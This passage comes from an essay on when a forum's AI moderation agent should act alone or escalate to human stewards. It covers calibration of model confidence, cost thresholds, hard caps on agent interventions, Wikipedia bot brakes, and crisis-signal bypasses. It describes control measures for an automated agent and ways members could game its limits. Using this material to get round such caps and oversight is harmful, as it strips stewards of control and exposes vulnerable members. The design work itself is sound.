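The two lines are probabilities, so the rule works only if the agent's scores match the actual chance that a message is an attack. Suppose that only 70% of the messages the agent scores at 0.95 are real attacks. The agent hides them all because their scores imply an average cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per message. The actual average is 0.3 × 10 = 3, three times the cost of asking a steward.

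*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposed a separate threshold for each class of case, which can partly compensate for the estimation errors. A forum never has exact probabilities in practice, so it can only approximate the best trade-off.

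Calibration can also fail when a tool moves to a new setting. Suppose a developer tests a tool on a collection in which half the messages are harmful, so the starting odds of harm are 1 to 1. Of the messages scored 0.90, 90% are in fact harmful, which makes the odds at that score 9 to 1. On the invented forum, only 1% of messages need a response, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. If harmful messages look the same in both places, and so do harmless ones, the odds at that score fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 0.08, and eleven of every twelve messages the agent hides at that score would be harmless.

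A forum therefore has to check the scores against its own messages. If the scores are accurate, about 90 of 100 messages scored around 0.90 should be real cases, give or take 6. The lower line takes more work to check, because 100 messages scored 0.02 should contain only two real cases, too few to distinguish 0.02 from 0.04. Checking 1,000 messages would take all of the stewards' time for more than eight days.

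### What a language model's confidence is worth

The easiest way to get a score from a language model is to ask how confident it is, but the answer is just more generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which most stated confidence fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. An agent that scores in multiples of five percentage points cannot apply a lower line of 0.02.

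*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of the inflation in stated confidence to a small set of components inside the models it studied. These components raised stated confidence whether or not the answer was correct, and adjusting only ten of them improved calibration considerably. The paper suggests that training a raw model to be an assistant may strengthen this effect.

Some recent models state much more accurate probabilities than others. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them give a probability for each answer. It graded them by *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, which is the score for guessing at random among four options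 and always stating 25%.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367. Within each family and generation, the larger model was better calibrated, which is a problem for a volunteer forum that can afford only a small one. The questions included arithmetic and recalling the fifth word of a chapter in a novel, so good calibration on them may not carry over to judging jokes about illness.

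Calibration may not even carry over to other questions about text. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no information about whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure mostly indicated which model had answered.

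The most useful comparison for moderation itself is *Safety-Flag* (Yibo Hu, 2026), which asked six general-purpose models with 7 to 32 billion parameters whether to flag each of about 1,400 items from seven existing safety tests. Hu recorded both the confidence each model stated and its *token probability*, the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer when generating it. All six models were overconfident by the second measure.

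A correction called *temperature scaling* reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a fixed number and converts back. That number, fitted on items with known answers, ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A raw probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.85 for OLMo and 0.62 for Llama. To reach the forum's upper line after correction, Llama's raw probability would have to be within about three billionths of 1, so Llama would hardly ever act alone.

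A forum needs the cases its agent is least sure about to be the ones it gets wrong, and temperature scaling cannot help with this because it does not improve the order of the scores. Hu tested how well confidence identifies errors by assuming that people reviewed the half of the items each model was least sure about. Gemma-2-9B's error rate was 17.3% on all items and 8.4% on the unreviewed half. OLMo's error rate on the unreviewed half was still 24.7%, although its token probabilities had the lowest calibration error of the five models in the main ranking. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability for every model, but worse at identifying errors. A forum may have to use stated confidence anyway, because some commercial models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, do not provide token probabilities.

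The models also made different kinds of errors. Llama flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo missed 54% of harmful ones. Training may explain some of this difference. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of older models in which models trained only to follow instructions tended to miss abuse, while models also trained on human preferences tended to flag too much content as abuse.

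A forum can be better off with a model that misses more harmful messages. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful and a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, as on the invented forum. Under Hu's cost formula and measured error rates, OLMo's errors are as bad as about 0.12 false alarms per message, compared with 0.19 for the more accurate Qwen2.5-32B. OLMo does better because it raises fewer false alarms, which make up most of the total when harmless messages are so common. But this comparison assumes the agents decide everything alone. If stewards are available, a forum could use a model that ranks cases well and set its own escalation lines.

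Half the examples in Hu's test set were harmful, and all were in English and lacked the surrounding conversation. The models tested were also smaller than the leading systems of 2026. A forum should therefore refit the temperature on its own messages instead of copying these values.

### A second model that predicts errors

Another approach is to combine several weak signals and learn from past mistakes which combinations predict an error. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), presented at the autonomous agents conference AAMAS, describes such a system. A language model first classifies a piece of content by answering "yes", "no", "not enough evidence" or "unclear definition". A second, much simpler model then estimates the probability that this answer is correct.

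The second model uses three groups of features from the first model's output. The first group describes the token probabilities, such as the probability of the top answer, its lead over the runner-up and how evenly the probabilities are spread. The second is the first model's stated confidence, both as a number and as one of five levels from very low to very high. The third records whether its answer was one of the two inconclusive options. The researchers trained the second model on cases with known answers, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that handles overlapping features well, and then calibrated its output.

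The system trusts the first model's answer when the estimated probability is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a person. Bachar and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised this cost on held-out data:

cost = *c*ₘ × (errors trusted) + (*c*ᵣ − *c*ₘ) × (errors escalated) + *c*ᵣ × (correct answers escalated)

Here *c*ₘ is the cost of an undetected error and *c*ᵣ the cost of a review. They set *c*ᵣ at about 0.64 of *c*ₘ.

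The method was tested on two datasets, one of 1,680 English texts labeled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and one of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The tests used nine language models, seven of them on both datasets.

The clearest gain was for GPT-4o-mini on the texts. The best single signal sent 331 cases to people (37% of the test set), while the second model sent 148 (16%) and cut the reported cost from $132 to $38. Right answers were also better separated from wrong ones, with a rise from 84% to 93% on a standard measure where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On the videos, the cost fell from $37 to $22 for GPT-4o-mini, but there was little or no saving for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.2 11B. Stated confidence was useful as one signal among several, since leaving it out raised costs by roughly 5–15%.

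The dollar savings are less convincing than the improved ranking. The formula is meant to measure cost relative to always trusting the model. By that standard, trusting an error should add nothing, and catching one should save *c*ₘ minus the price of the review. But the formula also adds *c*ₘ for each trusted error, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice.

The published scores are enough to recalculate the GPT-4o-mini result. Of 150 errors in the test set, the second model caught 105 and the best single signal caught 117. If each missed error counts as 1 and each review as 0.64, the second model's 45 missed errors and 148 reviews total 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about 140. The total is about 245 for the single signal and 150 for trusting every answer. The second model still has the lowest total, but it is only about 7% lower than with no review, while the reported dollar costs imply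 a saving of 70%.

A cost ratio of 0.64 is also above Chow's limit of 0.5, so if both kinds of error cost the same, a yes-or-no decision should never go to a person. Simply reversing the model's answer in all 148 escalated cases would have left about 88 errors and required no reviews. (A few of those answers may have been inconclusive, and they have no opposite.)

The better method depends on the ratio. At the settings tested, the single signal has the lower total loss once an error counts as more than about 15 reviews, because it catches 12 more errors. If an error counts as 50 reviews, as a missed attack does on the invented forum, the total losses are about 40 for the single signal and 48 for the second model. The second model's published threshold would be wrong for the forum, but with a new threshold it would probably have the lower loss again, since it ranks errors better.

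Bachar and colleagues state that changing the ratio does not alter the rankings, but their supporting table is hard to accept. With a fixed threshold, GPT-4o-mini's cost can only rise as reviews become more expensive, yet the table shows it falling from 78 to 38 before rising to 178.

Seven of the nine researchers work at Zefr, a company that moderates content, and the ratio reflects its business. They estimated the cost of an error from the revenue lost when customers leave over undetected mistakes, and even prompted the language model to act as a chief marketing officer. This is a reasonable way for a company to budget for reviewers, but it is a poor measure of harm to members, because someone who stops posting after an attack may not be a customer.

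On the videos, the second model appears to save money because errors are assigned a low cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it reduced escalations from 90 to 20 and the reported cost from $51 to $40. But judging from the published scores, it caught only about 8 of 45 errors, while the single signal caught roughly 30.

Bachar and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, but left those results out because the reasoning made the models more confident and harmed their calibration. The effect may depend on the model. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort, so more reasoning mostly helped. A forum that switches its agent's reasoning on or off should check the calibration again.

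### Missing evidence and unclear rules

When Bachar's system gives an inconclusive answer, the case goes to a senior reviewer if evidence is missing, or to whoever can revise the policy or retrain the model if the policy is unclear.

On the invented forum, the comment "Still pretending to be ill, then?" is hard to judge mainly for lack of evidence, and a steward who knows the two members might settle it in seconds. When a member posts a discount code for her own medication, the facts are clear, but the rule against advertising doesn't cover the case. One steward could decide her case, but the whole team should decide what the rule means, or the same question will soon come up again.

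The agent may not be able to tell the two apart. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had one model judge 1,000 English items from a hate-speech collection five times, each time from a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They compared the model's decisions and its reasons. Human annotators disagreed most about items on which the model gave similar reasons but reached different decisions.

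Combining reasons and decisions in this way predicted human disagreement better than stated confidence did, scoring 0.72 against 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. But it couldn't explain the disagreement. In one item, the writer complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything. The annotators may have weighed free expression differently, or they may have needed to know who "these people" were. Wawer and Chudziak accept that their method cannot distinguish these explanations, and that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones behind its decision.

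When stewards disagree about values, *p* becomes unclear because there is no settled fact about whether the case is real. The forum could define *p* as the share of its stewards who would call the message an attack, which would at least give the agent something to calibrate against. A score of 0.5 could then mean that half of the messages with that score are clear attacks, or that the stewards are split over each one. If the stewards are split, sending the message to only one of them makes the outcome depend on who is on duty.

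## Hard thresholds and case types that bypass the agent

Both escalation thresholds use the agent's score, so an agent that scores one kind of message wrongly will do so each time it appears. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) ran a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 comments that people had already rated. When the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic. Running the model again on the same comment barely changed its score. A statistical correction cut the calibration error on ordinary comments from 0.33 to 0.13. The best of 14 leading models had an error of only 0.05, though Yadav tested those on just 56 comments.

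Models also differ widely in when they hand a decision to a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then let each model act on the prediction or hand the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini did each equally often when the likely accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at 91%. A forum that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could therefore see far more handovers under the same rules.

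GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87% when the researchers stated the penalty for an error in the prompt and let the model reason. Training a smaller model on worked examples raised its share to 100%. That fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, which nobody supplies for a message in a quarrel.

A hard threshold takes the choice away from the model, because ordinary software does the counting.

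### What a fixed limit can count

The limits below are invented, like those for the bands.

| What the limit counts | Limit on the invented forum | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions against one member | Two in a week | The same misreading of the same person |
| People affected | 50 members per intervention | One mistake that silences a large discussion |
| Duration of a restriction | One hour, with no renewal | A short pause that turns into a ban |
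| Irreversible acts | None: no deletion, no removal, no public reply that names a member | Damage that a steward cannot repair |
| Objections to the agent | One | An argument between a member and a program |
| The agent's own total activity | 150 interventions a day | A fault that affects everybody at once |

The forum lists the forbidden acts by name, so the agent doesn't have to judge what counts as irreversible. The ban on renewals also matters, because an agent that could renew a one-hour pause 24 times could silence a member for a day without breaking the limit.

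Wikipedia's volunteers learned the need for the first limit from Automoderator, a program that undoes edits a model rates as likely to be bad. Many Wikipedias forbid an editor to undo others' work on a page more than three times in a row. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement a limit and configuration for same-user-same-page reverts in Automoderator* records that the program did not account for this rule. It left alone anyone who simply reversed its action, but if the person changed the edit slightly, it would undo their work indefinitely. In 2024 the developers added a setting that lets administrators cap how often it may act against one user on one page in 24 hours. Such a cap works even if the program cannot detect an edit war. Older bots already had similar caps. ClueBot NG acts against the same user on the same page at most once a day, and ChenzwBot only once per article.

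Evidence from Reddit gives some support to the limit on objections. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined 578,251 moderation actions in disputed cases, about 14% of the actions in its data. Bots took part in 46% of these cases, and human moderators typically reversed the bot's first decision, most often by restoring what it had removed. These findings don't cover undisputed cases, where the bots may have been right, but they suggest that a person should review a bot's decision once somebody contests it.

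A limit on total activity is harder to get right. AbuseFilter, another Wikipedia tool, lets volunteers write rules that warn editors, refuse edits or block accounts. A badly written rule could affect thousands of people, so the source code in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* includes an emergency brake. By default, it trips if a rule changed within the past day matches more than two recent edits and more than 5% of the total. The software then switches off the rule's most severe actions and notifies a person. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, one wiki's operator complained that two unlucky matches could trip the brake just after the counter had reset, and said he had raised the number to ten on his own wiki.

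The brake can also fail to stop the damage. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Automatically disabled AbuseFilter rule is not really disabled* (2017) reports that one rule on a small Wikipedia was matching 12% of edits. Administrators had received a notice that the software had disabled the rule, but the rule was still refusing edits every minute, and new and anonymous users had been unable to edit for almost a month. Wikimedia Phabricator's *'High rate of matches' notification is confusingly worded* explains that the brake stops a rule from blocking accounts or withdrawing their rights, but the rule still issues warnings and refuses edits.

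On the invented forum, all interventions, including private reminders, therefore stop once the count reaches 150. The limit applies every day because a company can update the model behind the agent without the forum changing anything. Tang and Green similarly propose capping how many people their bounded agents can reach and pausing an agent for review when it exceeds its cap.

### Why repeated flags mislead

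Reaching a limit on the agent should not be treated as evidence against the member, because a harmless member can collect several flags by chance. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and Ines writes 100 harmless messages a week. If the errors are independent, her chance of no false flags is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366, her chance of exactly one is 0.370, and her chance of exactly two is 0.185. Her chance of three or more in a week is therefore about 0.08.

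Over a year, she is almost certain to have at least one such week. If 1,400 members like her wrote all of the forum's messages, about 111 of them would collect three or more false flags in any given week. A steward might reasonably suspect a pattern after seeing three flags next to a name, so those 111 people would come under suspicion wrongly. Reviewing them all would also take about 16 of the stewards' 120 daily judgements.

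The calculation understates the risk because detectors do not make errors at random. If Ines's way of writing doubles her false-positive rate to 2%, her chance of three or more flags in a week rises from 8% to 32%. If one in ten of her messages contains an expression that always triggers the detector, the chance is 99.8%. A forum-wide average of 1% could hide this, because a tenth of the members could have a 10% rate while everyone else has no false flags.

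Such differences are well documented for dialects of English. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, review research in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. They also cite a test in which four detectors correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." A gay member who writes about his life could therefore be flagged three times in an afternoon.

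Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that one widely used model gave text in African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as text in standard American English. These averages don't show how many messages would cross a given threshold. But Ghimire's main point is that applying the same threshold to everyone looks neutral but turns the difference in scores into a difference in treatment.

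Changing what a flag can do is a better remedy than lowering the detector's sensitivity for those members, which, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, would also make it miss more of the abuse aimed at them. On the invented forum, only a breach that a steward has confirmed can justify a heavier penalty. The agent's own interventions count towards the limit of two, after which it has to stop. The steward who takes over sees that nobody has reviewed those interventions.

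### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

Repeated matches can be strong evidence if false matches are rare and unrelated. Apple (2021) planned to search for known images of child sexual abuse among photos that users uploaded to iCloud. Software on the user's device would compare a digital fingerprint of each photo with those of the known images. Encryption would prevent Apple from reading any match until an account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. Apple would then check the matches with a second, independent fingerprint, and a human reviewer would look at low-resolution copies before Apple disabled and reported the account.

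In a test on 100 million other photos, Apple found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million. Apple called this margin two orders of magnitude, although its own figures give a factor of about 33. Apple aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. If errors are independent, the assumed rate meets that target comfortably, because a library would need more than five million photos before its chance of 30 false matches reached one in a trillion.

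The assumption of independence is as doubtful here as it is for Ines. Open Privacy, a privacy research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew which photos the company had tested and that the matching might not treat all images alike. Someone who takes 30 nearly identical pictures of one scene could get 30 false matches from a single error.

Gizmodo (2022) reported in December that Apple had dropped the plan, so nobody found out how the threshold would have performed. In a letter to a campaign group, Apple (2023) said that it could not build the system without endangering users' security and privacy, and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to scan for others. Apple also mentioned innocent parents whom other companies' systems had flagged over photos of their babies, but did not discuss the threshold of 30.

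A forum could adopt the principle that passing a set number of flags leads to human review before any penalty, but not Apple's threshold of 30. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate errs 10,000 times as often as Apple assumed, so Ines would get 30 false flags in about 30 weeks. Some cases should go to a person at the first flag, because a member who writes that she has taken an overdose should not have to write it again before someone reviews it.

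### When acting never beats asking

The two-line rule relies on the assumption that intervening in a real case prevents all the harm. That is roughly true of hiding an insult, but not of replying to someone who may be suicidal. Let *A* be the cost of an automated response to a real case, including any harm the response causes or fails to prevent. The expected cost of acting is now *pA* + (1 − *p*)*I*, while the expected cost of leaving the message alone is still *pM* and the cost of escalating is still *R*.

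The expected loss from acting is a weighted average of *A* and *I*, so it is never lower than the smaller of the two. If both are greater than *R*, acting has a higher expected loss than escalating for every value of *p*.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a human review, 10 to a needless automated reply, 1,000 to a missed crisis, and 800 to an automated reply to a real crisis, because the reply prevents only a fifth of the harm.

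| Probability of a real crisis | Cost of leaving | Cost of acting | Cost of escalating | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 10.4 | 1 | Leave |
| 0.10 | 100 | 89 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.50 | 500 | 405 | 1 | Escalate |
| 0.99 | 990 | 792.1 | 1 | Escalate |

Unlike an insult, a possible cry for help has no upper threshold of certainty above which the agent should act alone. The expected harm of acting alone instead rises with the agent's certainty, because the agent may be the wrong one to answer even when it has correctly identified a cry for help.

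The argument only requires stewards to agree that a bad automated reply, whether to a real crisis or to a joke, is worse than the time a steward spends reading the message. They can agree on this even if they refuse to say how many reviews a missed crisis is worth. The argument also holds if stewards often make mistakes. If they mishandled one crisis in ten, the expected loss from escalating a message that is certain to be a crisis would be 101, still far less than 800.

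The result can change when *I* is smaller than *R*. Suppose the response is a discreet link to a helpline, and showing it needlessly causes a loss of only 0.1. If *A* is still 800, showing the link has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a crisis is between about 0.0005 and 0.0011. Stewards could handle such faint signals by putting the link at the top of every page, so that no agent has to decide who needs it.

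In the invented forum, three categories of case bypass the agent: signals of suicide, self-harm or threats to life; cases that involve minors; and cases of coercion. The argument for each bypass depends on whether *A* is high, which the algebra cannot establish.

A detector still has to separate the messages that go to a steward from those that nobody looks at. With these values of *R* and *M*, the threshold is *R*/*M*, or 0.001.

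### The order of checks

On the invented forum, each message goes through three checks in a fixed order.

1. Does the message belong to a bypass category? If so, it goes to a steward at once and the agent composes nothing.
2. Would an intervention break a hard threshold? If so, the agent stops and a steward decides.
3. Which band does the situation fall into, and is the score high enough for the agent to act alone?

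Suppose that Tom, while arguing with Ruth, writes, "None of this will matter after tonight." If the bands came first, the agent might treat this as part of the argument and hide the message, or slow the thread so that Tom could not write again for ten minutes. If the hard thresholds came first, the message might reach the stewards as an ordinary dispute in a queue of 120 cases. If the bypass comes first, a steward gets an urgent alert and Tom can keep writing.

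In the source code reproduced in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage*, Automoderator also checks a list of fixed exclusions before its model scores an edit. It skips new pages, edits by trusted users and edits that reverse its own work. If an edit passes every exclusion, the model scores it, and the program then compares the score with the threshold.

Automoderator first checks whether a human has blocked it, and stops if so. That is sensible for a tool that only undoes edits, but a forum that copied this design could lose its crisis alerts whenever a steward switched off a misbehaving agent or the agent reached its 150th intervention of the day. The bypass check therefore has to run as a separate program, so that alerts continue when the agent stops. It also should not exempt trusted members, who can be suicidal like anyone else.

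Civic AI recommends writing such red lines as rules that a machine can check, with refusal as the default in ambiguous cases. For the hard thresholds, this means the agent should wait for a steward if the forum's software no longer has an accurate count of the agent's interventions.

### Two crisis signals in 20,000 messages

Putting the bypass first helps only if stewards can keep up with the alerts. Suppose the detector catches 95% of crisis signals and wrongly flags 1% of other messages, which would be good for most detectors. On an average day, it flags 1.9 of the 2 real signals and about 200 of the other 19,998 messages, so stewards receive about 202 alerts, and only about one in 106 is real.

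Every one of these alerts warrants a review, because a 1-in-106 chance is well above the 0.001 threshold derived above. But the stewards can judge only 120 cases a day. If they reviewed alerts in random order and did nothing else, they would reach about 59% of them and miss roughly 320 crisis signals a year, including those the detector failed to flag.

A second check could examine the 202 alerts more closely. If it reduced the overall false-positive rate to 0.1% and kept 90% of the real cases that reach it, the stewards would receive about 22 alerts a day, about 20 of them false and 1.7 real, or one real case in 13. They could review all of these and have 98 judgements left for other cases. The agent's load would rise from 80 cases to about 100, because false alarms would take 20 of the judgements that stewards would otherwise spend on ordinary disputes.

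| | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 202 | 22 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 106 | 1 in 13 |
| Crisis signals missed in a year, with 120 judgements a day | About 320 | About 106 |
| Crisis signals missed in a year, with unlimited stewards | About 37 | About 106 |

The second check saves the stewards time but discards some real cases. If the forum had enough people to read every alert, it would do better without the check. Of the roughly 180 alerts the check drops each day, about one in 950 is real. Stewards who would read 1,000 messages to find one crisis should also read the dropped alerts when they have time.

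The calculation also assumes that the second check will clear nine out of ten of the first one's false alarms. If the second check is another language model, it may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same wrong answer to a question. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, so choosing two excellent models does not make their judgements independent. If the second check cleared only half of the false alarms, the stewards would still receive about 102 alerts a day, nearly as many as they can handle.

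Asking the same model twice is even worse, since Yadav found that its scores hardly changed. The second check needs information that the first did not have. The first might read single messages, and the second the whole thread and the author's other messages from that day. That context might show that "I'm going to kill myself" followed "if this printer jams again" and was probably an exaggeration. But the forum would have to decide whether its members accept a program that reads their recent messages, even for this purpose.

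### Crude limits, gaming and delay

Hard limits are crude: two mistaken reminders to Ines use up as much of the agent's allowance as two justified ones to Ruth, and slowing a thread of 51 people is hardly worse than slowing one of 50. This would be a serious fault if passing a limit triggered a penalty, but on the invented forum it triggers a review, so a badly placed limit mostly wastes a steward's time. A team can count these reviews and move the limit. Errors in a score are harder to notice because the agent acts on the score, possibly without anyone checking it.

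Fixed limits can still do harm if they are too crude. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that one system was right in 69.5% of cases when it decided all of them. When it acted only at a confidence of 0.8 or higher, it covered 48.7% of cases and was right in 84.5% of those. Its confidence scores therefore helped identify cases it was more likely to get right. A forum that used only fixed limits would ignore this information and send its stewards many easy cases, so confidence scores still apply within the bands.

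Members can also exploit known limits. Ruth could object to every reminder to make the agent leave her alone. Somebody could provoke the agent into 150 interventions in the morning, then start a campaign of abuse in the afternoon. But exploiting a limit is only worthwhile if nothing happens after the agent stops. Ruth's objection brings in a steward, who is harder to fool and may remember the last time she did this, and it doesn't lift any restriction already in place.

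The total limit is more vulnerable, because it removes the agent from the whole forum. One participant in the AbuseFilter discussion suggested counting the users affected, so that a single person could not set off a shutdown. The invented forum could likewise count no more than two per member toward the 150. A group with many accounts could still reach the limit, and the alert to the stewards would then be the only defence.

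Secret thresholds would be harder to exploit, but members could not check whether the agent obeys them. Apple intended to publish its threshold of 30, although an offender could have used it to stay below the limit. Publishing is the better choice for a limit meant to protect members from the agent.

Delay is the most serious drawback of sending cases to people. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that some labels on the social network Bluesky appeared within seconds of a post and others only after hours or days. The study inferred that the fast labels were automated and that the slow ones, which included labels for threats and rudeness, involved people. Because it based this inference on the delay itself, it cannot show how much of the delay people caused. Even so, a program can respond while volunteers are asleep.

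The argument for bypass can account for harm caused by delay. If waiting for a steward adds harm *D* in a real case, the expected loss from escalating is *R* + *pD*. Acting still never beats escalating as long as *I* is greater than *R* and *A* is greater than *R* + *D*. In the invented forum, where the loss from an automated reply is 800, the delay could do up to 799 in harm before this stopped being true. Beyond that, an imperfect reply now would be better than a good one in the morning, at least when the agent is nearly certain that the case is real.

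A holding action can reduce *D* in some cases, but it can do little for a member who has overdosed at three in the morning. The forum needs a person on call at that hour, inside or outside the community. A bypass that sends her case to an unread queue would be worse than the automated reply it replaced.

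## Crisis signals of suicide, self-harm and threats to life

Tom's message to Ruth, "None of this will matter after tonight," could mean that he plans to end his life or that he plans to delete his account. The detector only has to flag the message so that a steward can find out which. On the invented forum, a *crisis signal* is any message suggesting that someone's life or safety may be in danger now or soon, whether that person is the author, someone the author is worried about or someone the author threatens.

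### What counts as a signal

*Decision trees for moderation*, from New Zealand's online safety organisation Netsafe, includes a flowchart with three yes-or-no questions for posts about suicide and self-harm.

1. Is someone's life in imminent danger or at serious risk? If so, the moderator calls the emergency number, saves a screenshot and hides the post. The moderator also keeps the person talking, and asks where they are and whether there is someone to contact.
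2. Is someone showing suicidal intent? If so, the moderator hides the post, saves a screenshot and privately sends a fixed message with two helpline numbers.
3. Is it about a past trauma, or an emotional disclosure? If so, the moderator hides it or asks for a content warning, sends helpline links and talks it over with the other moderators.

If all three answers are no, the moderator helps the person reframe what they wrote and watches the replies. The question about danger comes first, so a moderator can call for help without first working out what the person intends. But the tree has no branch for someone worried about a friend or for a joke, and the invented forum adds both.

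| Type of message | Invented example | What the steward does |
|---|---|---|
| Present intent | "None of this will matter after tonight." | Writes to the author at once, and calls emergency services if the danger is immediate |
| Past experience | "I tried to end my life in 2019. I'm glad I'm still here." | Leaves it up, perhaps with a content warning, and checks on the author later that day |
| Worry about someone else | "My sister sent me a goodbye message and won't pick up." | Helps the author call emergency services where the sister lives |
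| Dark humour | "If this printer jams again I'm going to kill myself." | Reads the thread and usually does nothing |

The types overlap. A member may write about an old attempt because she is thinking about another, and someone who jokes every week about dying may one day mean it. When a message could belong to two types, the forum treats it as the more urgent one.

Netsafe's advice to hide posts is harder to apply on a support forum. *chatsafe 2.0* (2023), a set of guidelines for young people, acknowledges concern that some content about suicide leads to copycat acts, but also points to benefits of talking about it online, such as a sense of community. If the agent hid Tom's message, he might think the forum had rejected him, and a friend who would have phoned him might never see it. Under the *duty of care framework* of ReachOut, an Australian youth mental health service, moderators respond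 first and hide the post only if necessary. The invented forum does the same, except that the agent may hide details of a method as a holding action.

### What a generated reply can get wrong

Suppose the agent replies in the thread that it is sorry Tom is in such pain and that it is here for him. If he only meant that he was going to bed, forty people have seen it treat him as suicidal. If he did mean to end his life, the agent has offered him company it cannot provide. Other members may also hold back because they think somebody is looking after him.

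A reply can also be too agreeable. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with technology companies, lists validating someone's feelings without reinforcing harmful thinking as an unsolved problem. The worst replies give dangerous information. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reports that a paediatrician told Canadian MPs that chatbots have offered detailed advice on taking an overdose. This testimony doesn't show how often that happens, but one such reply could be fatal.

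Replies after a death can also do harm. Netsafe warns that New Zealand law restricts naming the method of a suspected suicide, or calling the death a suicide before a coroner has confirmed it. An agent that summarised a thread for grieving members could break that law.

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would require large chatbot services to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone. The chatbot would have to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* counts nearly a dozen US states with laws that require companion chatbots to detect such messages and connect users to crisis resources. None of those laws sets a specific threshold for ending the conversation. An analysis by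 the California State Assembly describes a bill that would require a warning and a referral to 988, the US crisis line, after a "credible crisis expression".

Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* objects that companies afraid of lawsuits will give everyone the 988 number or end conversations, which could prevent any help a chatbot might have given. The objection is strongest when the person has nobody else to talk to. It is weaker on a forum when a steward can reply within minutes, and stronger when the stewards are asleep.

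### Fixed helpline messages

A fixed message is a reasonable exception to the bypass because stewards write it in advance, so the agent cannot invent advice. The message may still do little good or go to the wrong people.

Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock ran a randomised trial on Koko, a peer-support app, and published it in the *Journal of Consulting and Clinical Psychology* in 2019. When a classifier judged that a post signalled a crisis, the app gave the person who wrote it referrals to crisis services. Only 21.8% of these people said they were very likely to use them. Many of the others said they just wanted to chat, or that their thoughts were too intense.

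The researchers also randomly assigned some users to receive a short automated exercise that addressed whatever was stopping them from seeking help. At a follow-up several hours later, use of crisis services was 23% higher in this group, but only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up. Because both groups had received the referrals, the trial supports the exercise more than the referral, and gives little reason to think a phone number alone is enough.

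A helpline message can be turned against people, as happened on Reddit. In 2020 the company began letting any user report another as being at risk, and an automated account then sent that person a private message with crisis resources. Some users reported people they were arguing with, because a message about suicide prompted by a stranger's report can read as an invitation to die. Reddit gave recipients a way to report this abuse and stop the messages. The text itself was harmless, but anyone could trigger it and nobody checked the report before the message went out.

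False alarms are a problem even without malice. After both checks, the invented forum's detector still raises about 20 false alerts a day. Sending a message for each would mean 7,300 needless messages a year, or about five for each of 1,400 members. Netsafe's text opens with a statement that the person seems to be having thoughts of self-harm or suicide. That is fine when a moderator has read the post, but it would alarm someone whose complaint about a printer had been mistaken for a crisis.

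The invented forum therefore lets software send a fixed message only under these conditions:

- No steward has opened the alert within ten minutes.
- The message is private, and explains that a program sent it and may have misunderstood.
- Reports from other members cannot trigger it.
- The alert stays open until a steward has dealt with it.

Members can turn the messages off, but stewards still receive the alerts. A steward can also send the same text by hand and add a sentence of their own.

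### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

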